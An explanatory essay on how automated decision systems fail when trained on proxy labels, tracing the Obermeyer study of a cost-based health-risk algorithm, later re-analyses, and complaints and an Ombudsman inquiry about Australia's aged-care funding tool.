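# Diagnosing failures in automated decision systems that optimise proxy variables, and how much transparency the diagnosis needs

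## What does it mean for a decision system to optimise a proxy?

An automated decision system is software whose score or rule decides, or helps decide, how an institution treats a person. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, schools use them to identify pupils who may drop out, and city agencies use them to ration housing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60 per cent of the US population lived in a jurisdiction that used risk assessment tools in pretrial release decisions.

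Most of these systems find what was associated with an outcome in past records, then use it to predict that outcome for new people. They can only predict outcomes that the records contain. A hospital may want to know who is ill but only have records of bills. A system that predicts bills as a proxy for illness can do so very accurately and still fail the patients it sorts. Post-hoc diagnosis means finding the cause of such a failure after the system is built or in use, and people disagree about how much of the system an investigator needs to see to do this.

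### The parts of a system

*Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) gives a small hiring example that contains nearly all the parts of a system that optimises a proxy. A company has records of past applicants. Each record contains features, which are facts such as the applicant's experience, education and zip code, and a label, which is the value the software will learn to predict. The label is 1 if the company offered the applicant a job and the applicant then stayed for at least two years, and 0 if not.

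Training is a search for a formula, the model, that turns features into a guess at the label. The search needs some number for how bad a candidate formula is, and the objective function supplies it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of past applicant $i$, $\tilde y_i$ for that applicant's label, $f$ for a candidate formula, and $\ell$ for a penalty that grows as the formula's guess gets further from the label. Training picks the $f$ with the lowest average penalty. If the penalty is the squared difference, there are plenty of records, and the formula is flexible, the chosen $f$ gives roughly the average label among people with the same features, written $E[\tilde Y \mid X=x]$.

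For a new applicant the model gives a score, say 0.72, meaning that about 72 in 100 past applicants like this one got an offer and stayed. The company sets a threshold, say 0.6, and makes offers to people above it. A threshold can come from a budget, as Liu and colleagues note, or from a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse. The final decision may or may not follow the score. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored a tool's suggestions for jobseekers.

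### Target, proxy label and proxy feature

The target is the property the institution wants to know or act on, which for the company is whether someone is a good employee. The company's files don't record this, so it trains on a proxy label, a recorded variable used in place of the target. The objective function contains the label, $\tilde y$, but no term for the target, $Y$. More training brings the score closer to $\tilde Y$, but whether it also brings the score closer to $Y$ depends on how the two are related, which training does not change.

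That link can be looser for some people than for others. Length of stay may go with gender, d'Alessandro and colleagues suggest, because the workplace is more pleasant for one gender than for the other. Say that women there do the job as well as men and leave sooner. Women and men with the same $Y$ then have different average values of $\tilde Y$, and an accurate model will score the women lower wherever the features give their gender away. This is label choice bias: a systematic error towards some people that arises because the proxy label departs from the target differently for them. For two groups $a$ and $b$,

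$$E[\tilde Y \mid Y=y,\,G=a]\;\neq\;E[\tilde Y \mid Y=y,\,G=b].$$

A label that understated everybody's merit by the same amount would leave the ranking of applicants as it was.

A proxy feature is easy to confuse with a proxy label. It is an input that carries information about another attribute, such as gender or race. A zip code, for example, may carry information about race. In redlining, the classic abuse, a lender refuses people because of their zip code alone. Deleting the zip code from the hiring model might be a good idea, but the model would still use length of stay as a proxy label for merit.

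Label bias and proxies for group membership interact. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that add increasing amounts of label bias to several data sets. Unfairness between groups rose faster where the features were strong proxies for group membership, and in two data sets with weak proxies, even the largest amount of label bias made no significant difference. This makes sense because a model can reproduce a label's bias against a group only if its inputs contain some information about who belongs to that group.

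### How a label can miss its target

Sometimes the label and the target are different kinds of property. A widely used American algorithm that ranked patients for extra care used spending as a proxy for illness, but a very ill person can cost little because she has trouble getting to a doctor. Eran Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, treats this difference in kind as the usual meaning of proxy bias.

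The records may also be incomplete. When arrests are the proxy for crime, and police patrol one of two equally law-abiding streets twice as much, that street will show more arrests. Some outcomes are never recorded. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. One of the fifteen data scientists interviewed by Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) for *Measurement as Bricolage* had a promising model for coeliac disease, trained on test results, but then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked sick. The team had planned to use the model on everyone who came to the clinic, and dropped the project when it could not find a solution.

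The remaining gap is harder to see, because the label is the right kind of thing and every entry may be correct. Take a school that wants to know which pupils will drop out unless it helps them, and trains a model on records of who dropped out. Pupils with many absences drop out 40 per cent of the time without tutoring and 10 per cent of the time with it. In past years the school tutored four in five of them, chosen by lot. Their recorded dropout rate is therefore

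$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 16\%.$$

Other pupils got no tutoring and dropped out at a rate of 20 per cent. The model accurately scores the frequent absentees as the safer group. If a school then assigns tutoring by score, it will take tutoring away from the pupils who need it most.

Liu and colleagues write $Y(0)$ for the outcome a person would have without the intervention. The school needs $E[Y(0)\mid X]$, but the model estimates $E[Y\mid X]$, which averages the outcomes of treated and untreated pupils according to how often past staff intervened. Liu and colleagues find that estimating $E[Y\mid X]$ is more common in practice.

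Tal calls this sort of mismatch target specification bias. It arises when the target represented in the data differs from the target as decision-makers would define it. He intends the term to be broader than proxy bias, because the mismatch can persist when label and target are the same kind of property. His example is a skin cancer screening model that learns from biopsy results. Black patients in the US are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so early-stage samples from them may be scarce. Even if each biopsy is reliable and the data set accurately reflects how doctors diagnose, the model still doesn't predict what the doctor wants to know, which is what diagnosis this patient would get if diagnosis worked equally well for everyone.

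That example could also count as a case of patchy records, and the border does not look sharp. Tal draws it because the remedies differ. Picking a better column is a remedy for proxy bias, but it can never fully cure target specification bias, because labels describe the world as it was, while the target belongs to a world in which everyone got the same care, and nobody can collect data there. He compares the problem with atomic clocks. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has, so the people who run the clocks estimate how far each one strays from the ideal and include that in its stated uncertainty. Gathering more records from the same hospital does not help either, since the process that slants them stays the same. Somebody has to know what that process is, or guess and then test the guess.

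This seems right, though it leaves room for many partial fixes. In the school example, one in five absentees received no tutoring, and 40 per cent of those students dropped out. A column recording who had tutoring would have revealed the answer, but only because the school chose who got tutoring by lot. Where doctors treat the sickest patients most intensively, untreated patients differ from treated ones, so comparing them relies on assumptions that may not be testable from the data alone.

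### How a vague goal becomes a column

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observed how a label was chosen and found that the choice was gradual, rather than one person picking the wrong label at a meeting. One of the two worked for six months of 2017 on the data science team of a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of "leads", people who wanted a car loan and had poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

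Nobody could define lead quality. Some staff thought it depended on salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They did agree that a good lead brings the dealer business, so a good lead came to mean one that the particular dealer was likely to finance. The obvious label was the dealers' own past decisions, but few dealers shared those with CarCorp, and the others had little reason to start.

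The team did have credit scores for about 10 per cent of leads, but only as ranges, because US law kept CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. Different suppliers divided the ranges at different points, which made them awkward to use as labels. According to the business analysts, conventional market wisdom was that a score above 500 greatly improves a person's chances of getting a loan. The team then defined "quality" by whether a lead's score was above 500, which left only two classes to predict.

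The models did not work because too many leads fell between 476 and 525, where they did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Adding free tax data by zip code did not help. The team could have bought better data, but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. The project stopped two months later.

Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies, in which credit score stood in for dealers' decisions, dealers' decisions for the chance of a loan, and the chance of a loan for quality. Each step was sensible at the time, but the steps changed which applicants would reach a dealer. With dealers' decisions as the label, nearly every applicant would have gone to some dealer. With the cutoff at a credit score of 500, a person with a score of 480 might never have reached one, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas decline to say which version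 is fairer, since the first would also have copied whatever prejudices the dealers had. The team did not explicitly debate which was fairer, and its choice depended far more on data availability, cost and business needs.

That is one project, and it never went live, though Passi and Barocas report similar dynamics in others at the same firm. Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest the same pattern. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found the first choice, a heart outcome, hard to predict, and switched to a kidney outcome closely related to measurements already among the features. Another would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, the chance that it ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Interviewees were much more relaxed about validity, meaning whether the label captured what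 they cared about. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because accuracy, unlike validity, comes as a single number. Their sample is small and comes from their own professional networks, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, a process that rejects labels for being hard to predict will tend to end with one that is easy to predict, however well or badly it represents the target.

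Scarce data can also lead modellers to use a proxy. A city may care most about violent crime, which is rare, so a modeller who wants more examples adds petty offences to the label. d'Alessandro and colleagues point out that the petty offences, being more common, then dominate what the model learns. Liu and colleagues question whether predicting medical costs was a naive mistake, because much of the data collection in health care exists to support insurance billing.

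### Why good accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, which are records kept back from training. Those records carry the same label, so the check measures how well the model predicts spending or arrest, but not how closely spending matches illness or arrest matches crime. Passi and Barocas go further and write that when training and test data share the same mislabelling, there is no way to know when the model is wrong. Their claim holds only until someone brings in a second measure of the target from another source.

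Calibration has the same weakness. Scores are calibrated when they match realised outcomes, so that about 30 in 100 people with a score of 0.3 turn out to have the outcome. Scores can be perfectly calibrated for the proxy label but badly calibrated for the target. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) summarises a 2020 result by Boeschoten and colleagues that fairness checks can mislead in this way too if they count errors against the proxy.

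### What an investigator may get to see

A rejected applicant's lawyer who suspects a problem with the hiring model might get record access. This would give her the stated objective, the training data, and past scores, decisions and later outcomes, but not the model itself. From these records she would learn that the training label was whether an employee stayed two years, and she could compare the scores with, for example, later performance reviews.

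She might instead get query access, which lets her submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. d'Alessandro and colleagues describe the typical use, which doesn't require seeing inside the system. The tester runs a batch of applicants, invented if necessary, through the system twice, with the protected attribute set to one value for all of them and then to the other, and averages the difference in output.

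Model access means access to the code, formula or weights that produce the score. A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its rule directly, as with a table that gives two points for a degree and one for each year of experience. Access and interpretability are separate, because someone who has every weight of a large neural network still cannot read its rule, and a company can keep a one-page points table secret.

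A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method, after training, to explain the output of a model that nobody can read. ("Post-hoc" has the same meaning in "post-hoc diagnosis", which concerns a failure rather than an output.) A common form is feature attribution, which credits part of a prediction to each input. If the average score is 0.50 and this applicant has 0.72, an attribution might add 0.15 for experience and 0.10 for education, and subtract 0.03 for the zip code. Together with the average, those amounts add up to the model's prediction of the label.

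One view is that a diagnosis needs an interpretable model, because people cannot find a fault in a rule they cannot read. Another is that the objective, the data and the outcomes are enough, because a badly chosen label appears in the records and would be just as wrong whatever formula was used to predict it. Tal's position doesn't fully match either view. He lists a more transparent model among the ways to form a hypothesis about what skewed the data, but he also thinks it takes clinical judgement to tell which of the model's patterns matter. Whether a diagnosis needs an interpretable model therefore depends largely on whether an investigator with good records could work out where to look for the fault without one.

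## How was the failure of a health-need algorithm traced?

The best-known attempt to find such a fault from records examined an American algorithm that ranked patients by expected spending. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used data from one hospital to trace the algorithm's failure to the label it was trained to predict. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

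### The programme and its score

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the US each year.

The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. For each patient and year, the algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications, detailed costs). The developer had excluded race from the inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th, it sent background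 information to their doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

The scores alone would not have revealed the failure. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th, and Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the group above the 97th percentile but only about 12 per cent of the sample. However, Black patients were much sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, so a fair test had to check whether their scores were high enough for how ill they were.

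### From the gap to the label

Obermeyer and colleagues began by comparing the health of patients with the same score. If the score reflects need for care equally well for everyone, then

$$E[Y\mid R=r,\,G=\text{Black}]=E[Y\mid R=r,\,G=\text{White}],$$

where $R$ is the score, $Y$ is how ill the patient turns out to be, and $G$ is race. This did not hold. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

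Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research associates with a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

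The researchers had found a failure but not its cause. Poor fit for Black patients could have produced the same gap. Because the model was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year, the researchers repeated the comparison with cost in place of health, and the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups, which makes poor fit an unlikely explanation, since a model that had learned little about Black patients should have mispredicted their costs too.

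That left the relation between cost and health, which could be examined without the algorithm. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the specific conditions were also held constant. This gap reflects label choice bias. It is easy to miss because Black patients were sicker overall, so their average cost was higher than White patients' ($8,442 against $7,540). Black patients also generated less spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

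The hospital's data do not show why less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport, work and childcare may contribute, along with distrust of the health system and bias among doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more preventive care.

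On average, Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, but Black and White patients with the same score cost the same. At any given score, Black patients must therefore be sicker. For example, if a Black patient with five conditions and a White patient with four will each cost $20,000 next year, a model that predicts cost perfectly must give them the same score.

### Changing only the label

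As an experiment, the authors then trained three models in the same way on two thirds of the hospital's records, excluding race and changing only the label. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The table shows results for the remaining third. Each row describes the patients whom one model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and the middle columns give their share of everyone's costs or conditions.

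| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform similarly overall, and the model trained on total cost does slightly better on avoidable costs than the one trained on chronic conditions. However, the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured label. That seems right if the check pools all patients. Cost would have failed a check that compared it with health within each race, and the hospital already had the records needed to run one.

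The cost model built for the experiment differs from the commercial one. The manufacturer trained its model on a national data set, and that model's top group at this hospital was 17.7 per cent Black, compared with 14.1 per cent for the experimental model. The experiment shows that the choice of label can produce a gap of this kind, but not exactly how much of the commercial score's gap came from that choice.

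### Where the 46.5 per cent comes from

The paper's headline number, a rise in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. If a White patient just above that line has two chronic conditions and a Black patient just below it has five, the simulation gives the place to the Black patient. It repeats such swaps until the next White patient to lose a place is as ill as the next Black patient to gain one.

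A hospital would probably not reach 46.5 per cent with a better algorithm, because the simulation uses conditions recorded in the year the score is meant to predict, which no algorithm has in advance. The simulation also gives every place taken from a healthier White patient to a Black patient, never to a sicker White patient who was also below the threshold. The 46.5 per cent measures how unequal the original ranking was at the threshold. The 26.7 per cent in the table is a better guide to the effect of a new label.

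### What doctors' discretion corrected

Doctors as well as the score influenced enrolment, so they could in principle have corrected the score's errors. The hospital enrolled 1.3 per cent of the sample, and 19.2 per cent of those enrolled were Black. To measure the effect of doctors' discretion, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated drawing patients at random within each percentile of the score, at the rate at which the hospital had actually enrolled people from that percentile. Of the patients drawn, 18.3 per cent were Black. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent, and ignoring the original score and choosing those with the worst predicted health overall would have raised it to 29.2 per cent.

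Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias. This may overstate the doctors' effect, as the paper reports a P value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than those selected by the lottery, accounting for 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions against 3.4 per cent. Doctors may not be responsible for all of this, since eligibility rules also affected who could enrol.

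### What the authors had to work with

The researchers had the claims data that fed the algorithm, the score it gave each patient, and its objective, including the label it was trained to predict. They also had later outcomes (diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, costs and enrolment) and patients' self-reported race, which the algorithm never received.

| Step | Records it used |
|---|---|
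| Compare health at equal score | Scores, race, diagnoses, test results |
| Compare cost at equal score | Scores, race, later costs |
| Compare cost at equal health | Race, later costs, diagnoses |
| Retrain on other labels | Earlier claims, later costs and diagnoses, race |

The diagnosis relied on extensive record access. No step involved reading the model's weights or required query access, and neither the comparison of cost at equal health nor the retraining used the commercial scores.

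The researchers set a higher requirement in their introduction, arguing that without an algorithm's training data, objective function and prediction methodology, outsiders can only guess at the mechanism behind a disparity. Knowing the objective did help them decide which comparison to run next. But they managed without the manufacturer's national training data, and none of the four steps depends on what kind of formula turned claims into scores.

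### The manufacturer's own check

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on a national data set of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure of bias, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This difference was in the same direction as the hospital's, but its size is hard to compare because the paper does not give the number of Black patients behind the total.

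The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a repair. They kept the sample, the inputs and the training process, but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the hospital experiment, because the label changed within the manufacturer's own set-up. The size of the drop is slightly misleading, though, because the new label included health and the result was also measured by health, so some improvement was to be expected.

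### How well the finding holds up

Evidence from one hospital is limited, even with the manufacturer's check. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar pattern in a nationally representative American survey. Among the tenth of patients with the highest spending, Black patients were in worse health than White patients, and models trained to predict high spending reproduced the difference. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that sells competing models, applied a definition of bias based on the 2019 paper to two of its own models and found no indication of bias. Those models predict from diagnoses and are meant for people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Milliman was testing its own product, but its result could still be correct, since the problem may well vary with the population and the inputs.

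The comparison measure includes a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes. At the hospital in the 2019 study, Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94. If Black patients' illnesses are missed more often as a result, the real gap in health at a given score may be larger than one condition.

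The biomarkers help because a blood sugar reading does not depend on whether a doctor has recorded a diagnosis of diabetes. However, someone still has to order the test, and if doctors tested Black patients only when they looked seriously ill, the readings would exaggerate the gap. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues avoid this bias by using a national survey that gave everyone a blood test, whereas hospital records contain only the tests that were ordered. Still, the diagnoses and readings agreed, even though they have different flaws.

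The programme itself may also change the label. Enrolled patients see more nurses and doctors, which may raise their costs without making them any sicker. The original records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic copy, in which artificial patients statistically resemble the real ones. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, used it to measure how often patients' costs were a wrong guide to their need. They classed patients above the 55th percentile for cost as high-cost, and those above the 55th percentile for number of chronic conditions as high-need. Among low-need patients, 37 per cent were high-cost overall, compared with 64 per cent of those enrolled.

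Closer supervision could explain this. Selection could too, since the hospital enrolled people partly because the algorithm predicted that their care would be expensive. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues acknowledge that enrolment was not random, but they think the main finding probably holds. Only about 1 per cent of patients were enrolled, and the 2019 study had checked whether the programme affected Black and White patients differently and found no sign that it did.

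Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used the same synthetic data to examine which patients the algorithm disadvantaged. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients with similar medical histories. Overall, the predictions were almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But they were 0.78 conditions too low for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, and too high in the four healthier groups. The hypertension group contained about 49 per cent of Black patients' records, against 33 per cent of White patients'.

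Some of the harm to Black patients therefore came from an error that affected the sickest patients of both races, but within the hypertension group, the score still understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Modenesi and colleagues removed most of the overall gap by training an otherwise identical model on health instead of cost. Their cost-trained model also overstated women's conditions relative to men's by 0.73, so a spending label can favour one group while harming another. Their audit, like the original study, used no model internals. It could not detect bias in the record of chronic conditions because it used that record as the ground truth.

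In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) suggest that the choice of inputs matters as well as the label. They used the synthetic data to train two models to predict future cost, one with all 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out demographics and past spending. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients, regardless of how many places were available.

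A model trained on a proxy label can sometimes predict the true target better with fewer inputs. Two patients may have identical diagnoses, for example, but one spent far more last year because she could easily get to a specialist. Her past spending helps predict her future spending but may reveal little about how ill she is. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove, under a linearity assumption, that dropping an input improves predictions of the target when, among people alike on the other inputs, that input is related to the proxy label but has no relation, or the opposite relation, to the target. Obermeyer and colleagues had argued that the remedy was to change the label. A hospital with only cost data to train on could apparently still reduce the damage by choosing its inputs carefully, although the label would remain wrong.

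These re-analyses all use the same artificial copy of one hospital's records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used data from new patients. They also all measure need, whereas the programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most. The hospital assumed that these were the neediest patients.

### What happened to the algorithm

The 2019 paper does not name the manufacturer. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum publicly welcomed the researchers' confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. This is accurate, and Optum was using the second row of the paper's table of steps as a defence. Cost was also the industry's usual measure. When the Society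 of Actuaries (2016) compared ten widely used risk tools, including Optum's, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments asked UnitedHealth to either prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

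It is much less clear what happened to the product, including whether the combined label ever reached customers. The researchers wrote in 2019 that they were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, to build better health measures into a future version. An undated Optum white paper describes a risk engine that still predicts cost, along with hospital admission and avoidable emergency visits. The white paper does not link those predictions to the 2019 findings.

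Some newer tools use other labels. The Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026) documents risk models used in Maryland. One outcome in it is based on federal definitions of hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent. This is close to the avoidable-cost label in the 2019 experiment, where predicting avoidable costs selected more Black patients than predicting total cost, but fewer than predicting chronic conditions.

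## How does such a failure come to light?

The researchers in the hospital study found the failure by comparing how ill patients with the same score were. A hospital that buys a score to predict cost has no routine reason to make this comparison, and its ordinary checks would have found no problem. A patient, a family or a member of staff may instead be the first to object that a result is wrong, but it is hard to know how much that objection proves.

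### Why routine monitoring stays quiet

Once a system is in use, its operators can keep checking it as its developers did, by comparing predictions with what the institution later records. If the label and the target use the same scale, the error for person $i$ has two parts:

$$f(x_i)-y_i=\big(f(x_i)-\tilde y_i\big)+\big(\tilde y_i-y_i\big).$$

A dashboard that tracks accuracy on the proxy label measures the first bracket. It leaves out the second, the gap between label and target, because the institution has not recorded the target, $y_i$.

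Some faults don't affect any measure of accuracy. In 2022 a change in Australian law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments, but nobody added that step to the software, which went on cancelling them automatically. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the error went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. This fault was legal and didn't involve a proxy label, but it was similarly invisible from inside because the software was working as programmed.

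### A funding tool that assessors cannot overrule

Since November 2025, Australia's Support at Home programme has used software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to set how much the government pays for an older person's care at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters answers about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

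The target is the support a person needs to live safely at home. According to the same article, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they receive, and find out which levels of care lead to good outcomes for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts looked at assessment answers and estimated how much support each person would need. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it may never have been trained in the usual sense. The experts' estimates still serve as proxy labels, because they stand in for a need that nobody measured.

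An expert's estimate probably measures need better than a hospital bill does. But experts disagree, and without data on outcomes nobody can check which is right. The programme's aim is also open to dispute. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) argues that the programme must put early support first, to prevent frailty and slow decline. If so, even an accurate estimate of the help someone needs today could be the wrong label.

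Assessors cannot change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. The government removed their power to override it, against expert advice, because it wanted consistent results across thousands of people. A Senate inquiry heard that free text assessors typed during initial assessments did not count towards the final assessment either, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

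There was a case for limiting discretion. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, has said the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. It also mentions press reports of people whose funding fell on reassessment even though their needs had grown. If the minister is right, some of those people may have been overfunded before, so a fall alone does not show that the new level is wrong. But consistency is a weak test of a rules-based tool, because the same answers always produce the same level, whether or not that level is enough.

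### What complaints can and cannot show

By late March 2026, some 800 people had formally asked for a review of their assessments. Requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and advocacy rose by 50 per cent over three months. Many people were evidently unhappy or confused, but these figures are a poor guide to how often the tool was wrong. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, before the new programme began. If they kept up that pace, 800 requests in five months would be about one for every hundred assessments. The rate could be this low because errors are rare or because few people know how to contest them.

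Complaints are also almost entirely about receiving too little, because people who receive too much have no reason to appeal. Even if every complaint were justified, the complaints would not show whether the tool awarded too little on average.

The outcomes of reviews are more informative. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and a further 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on, but only 24 per cent of all 541 requests. The 59 per cent figure is high enough to justify an investigation, but it cannot be applied to everyone the tool assessed, because people with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a review and see it through. The report also gives no reasons for the changes. A reviewer might have corrected a wrongly entered answer, for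 instance, which would not be an error in the algorithm.

A single complaint can sometimes reveal more than an aggregate figure, because someone can trace it through the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong* grew out of one man's complaint about his and his family's visas. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that agencies must be willing to consider that an automated output could be wrong, and to check it when there is a serious question about it. In the aged-care case, one family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Somebody would have to trace her answers through the priority rules to learn whether that wait was a mistake, and whose mistake it was.

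The charity MND Australia raised a similar concern when the Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. It warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the algorithm itself.

### What the inquiries established

The Ombudsman published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. He found that the health department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Most of the detailed findings reported in the press concern secrecy, oversight and the law.

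The public had no meaningful explanation of how the tool turned answers into results, and the Ombudsman called it a "technological black box". The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier government scheme whose software miscalculated welfare debts. One would have given people explanations they could understand, a way to contest a result, and access to the rules and code behind it. The other would have set up an agency to check automated decisions. On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

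The department defended its testing by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and the 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout. The department's account and the Senate evidence can both be true if the trials tested the questions but not the rules that now turn answers into funding.

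There is much less evidence about wrong outcomes. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the system had led to unfair outcomes and that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate. But according to EconoTimes, the investigation did not test whether results were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong one. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) likewise says that the Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical merit. Orange City Life quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system is fair and consistent. He had good grounds for saying so, but that lack of confidence does not show that the results were wrong.

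No one has established the cause of the results that people complain about. The department has blamed the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The Ombudsman's findings give this explanation some support, but they also point to a failing by the department, which had not checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

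The experts' estimates may also have been too low, or the final rules may give less than the experts recommended. The Hindustan Times article raises the second possibility and suggests that the tool may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs. The tool also combines eleven assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and the article argues that those errors compound. A shortage of money could keep funding low even if everyone had estimated need correctly. Of these faults, only low expert estimates would lie in the proxy label. To tell the faults apart, an investigator would need the experts' estimates, the rules and later outcomes.

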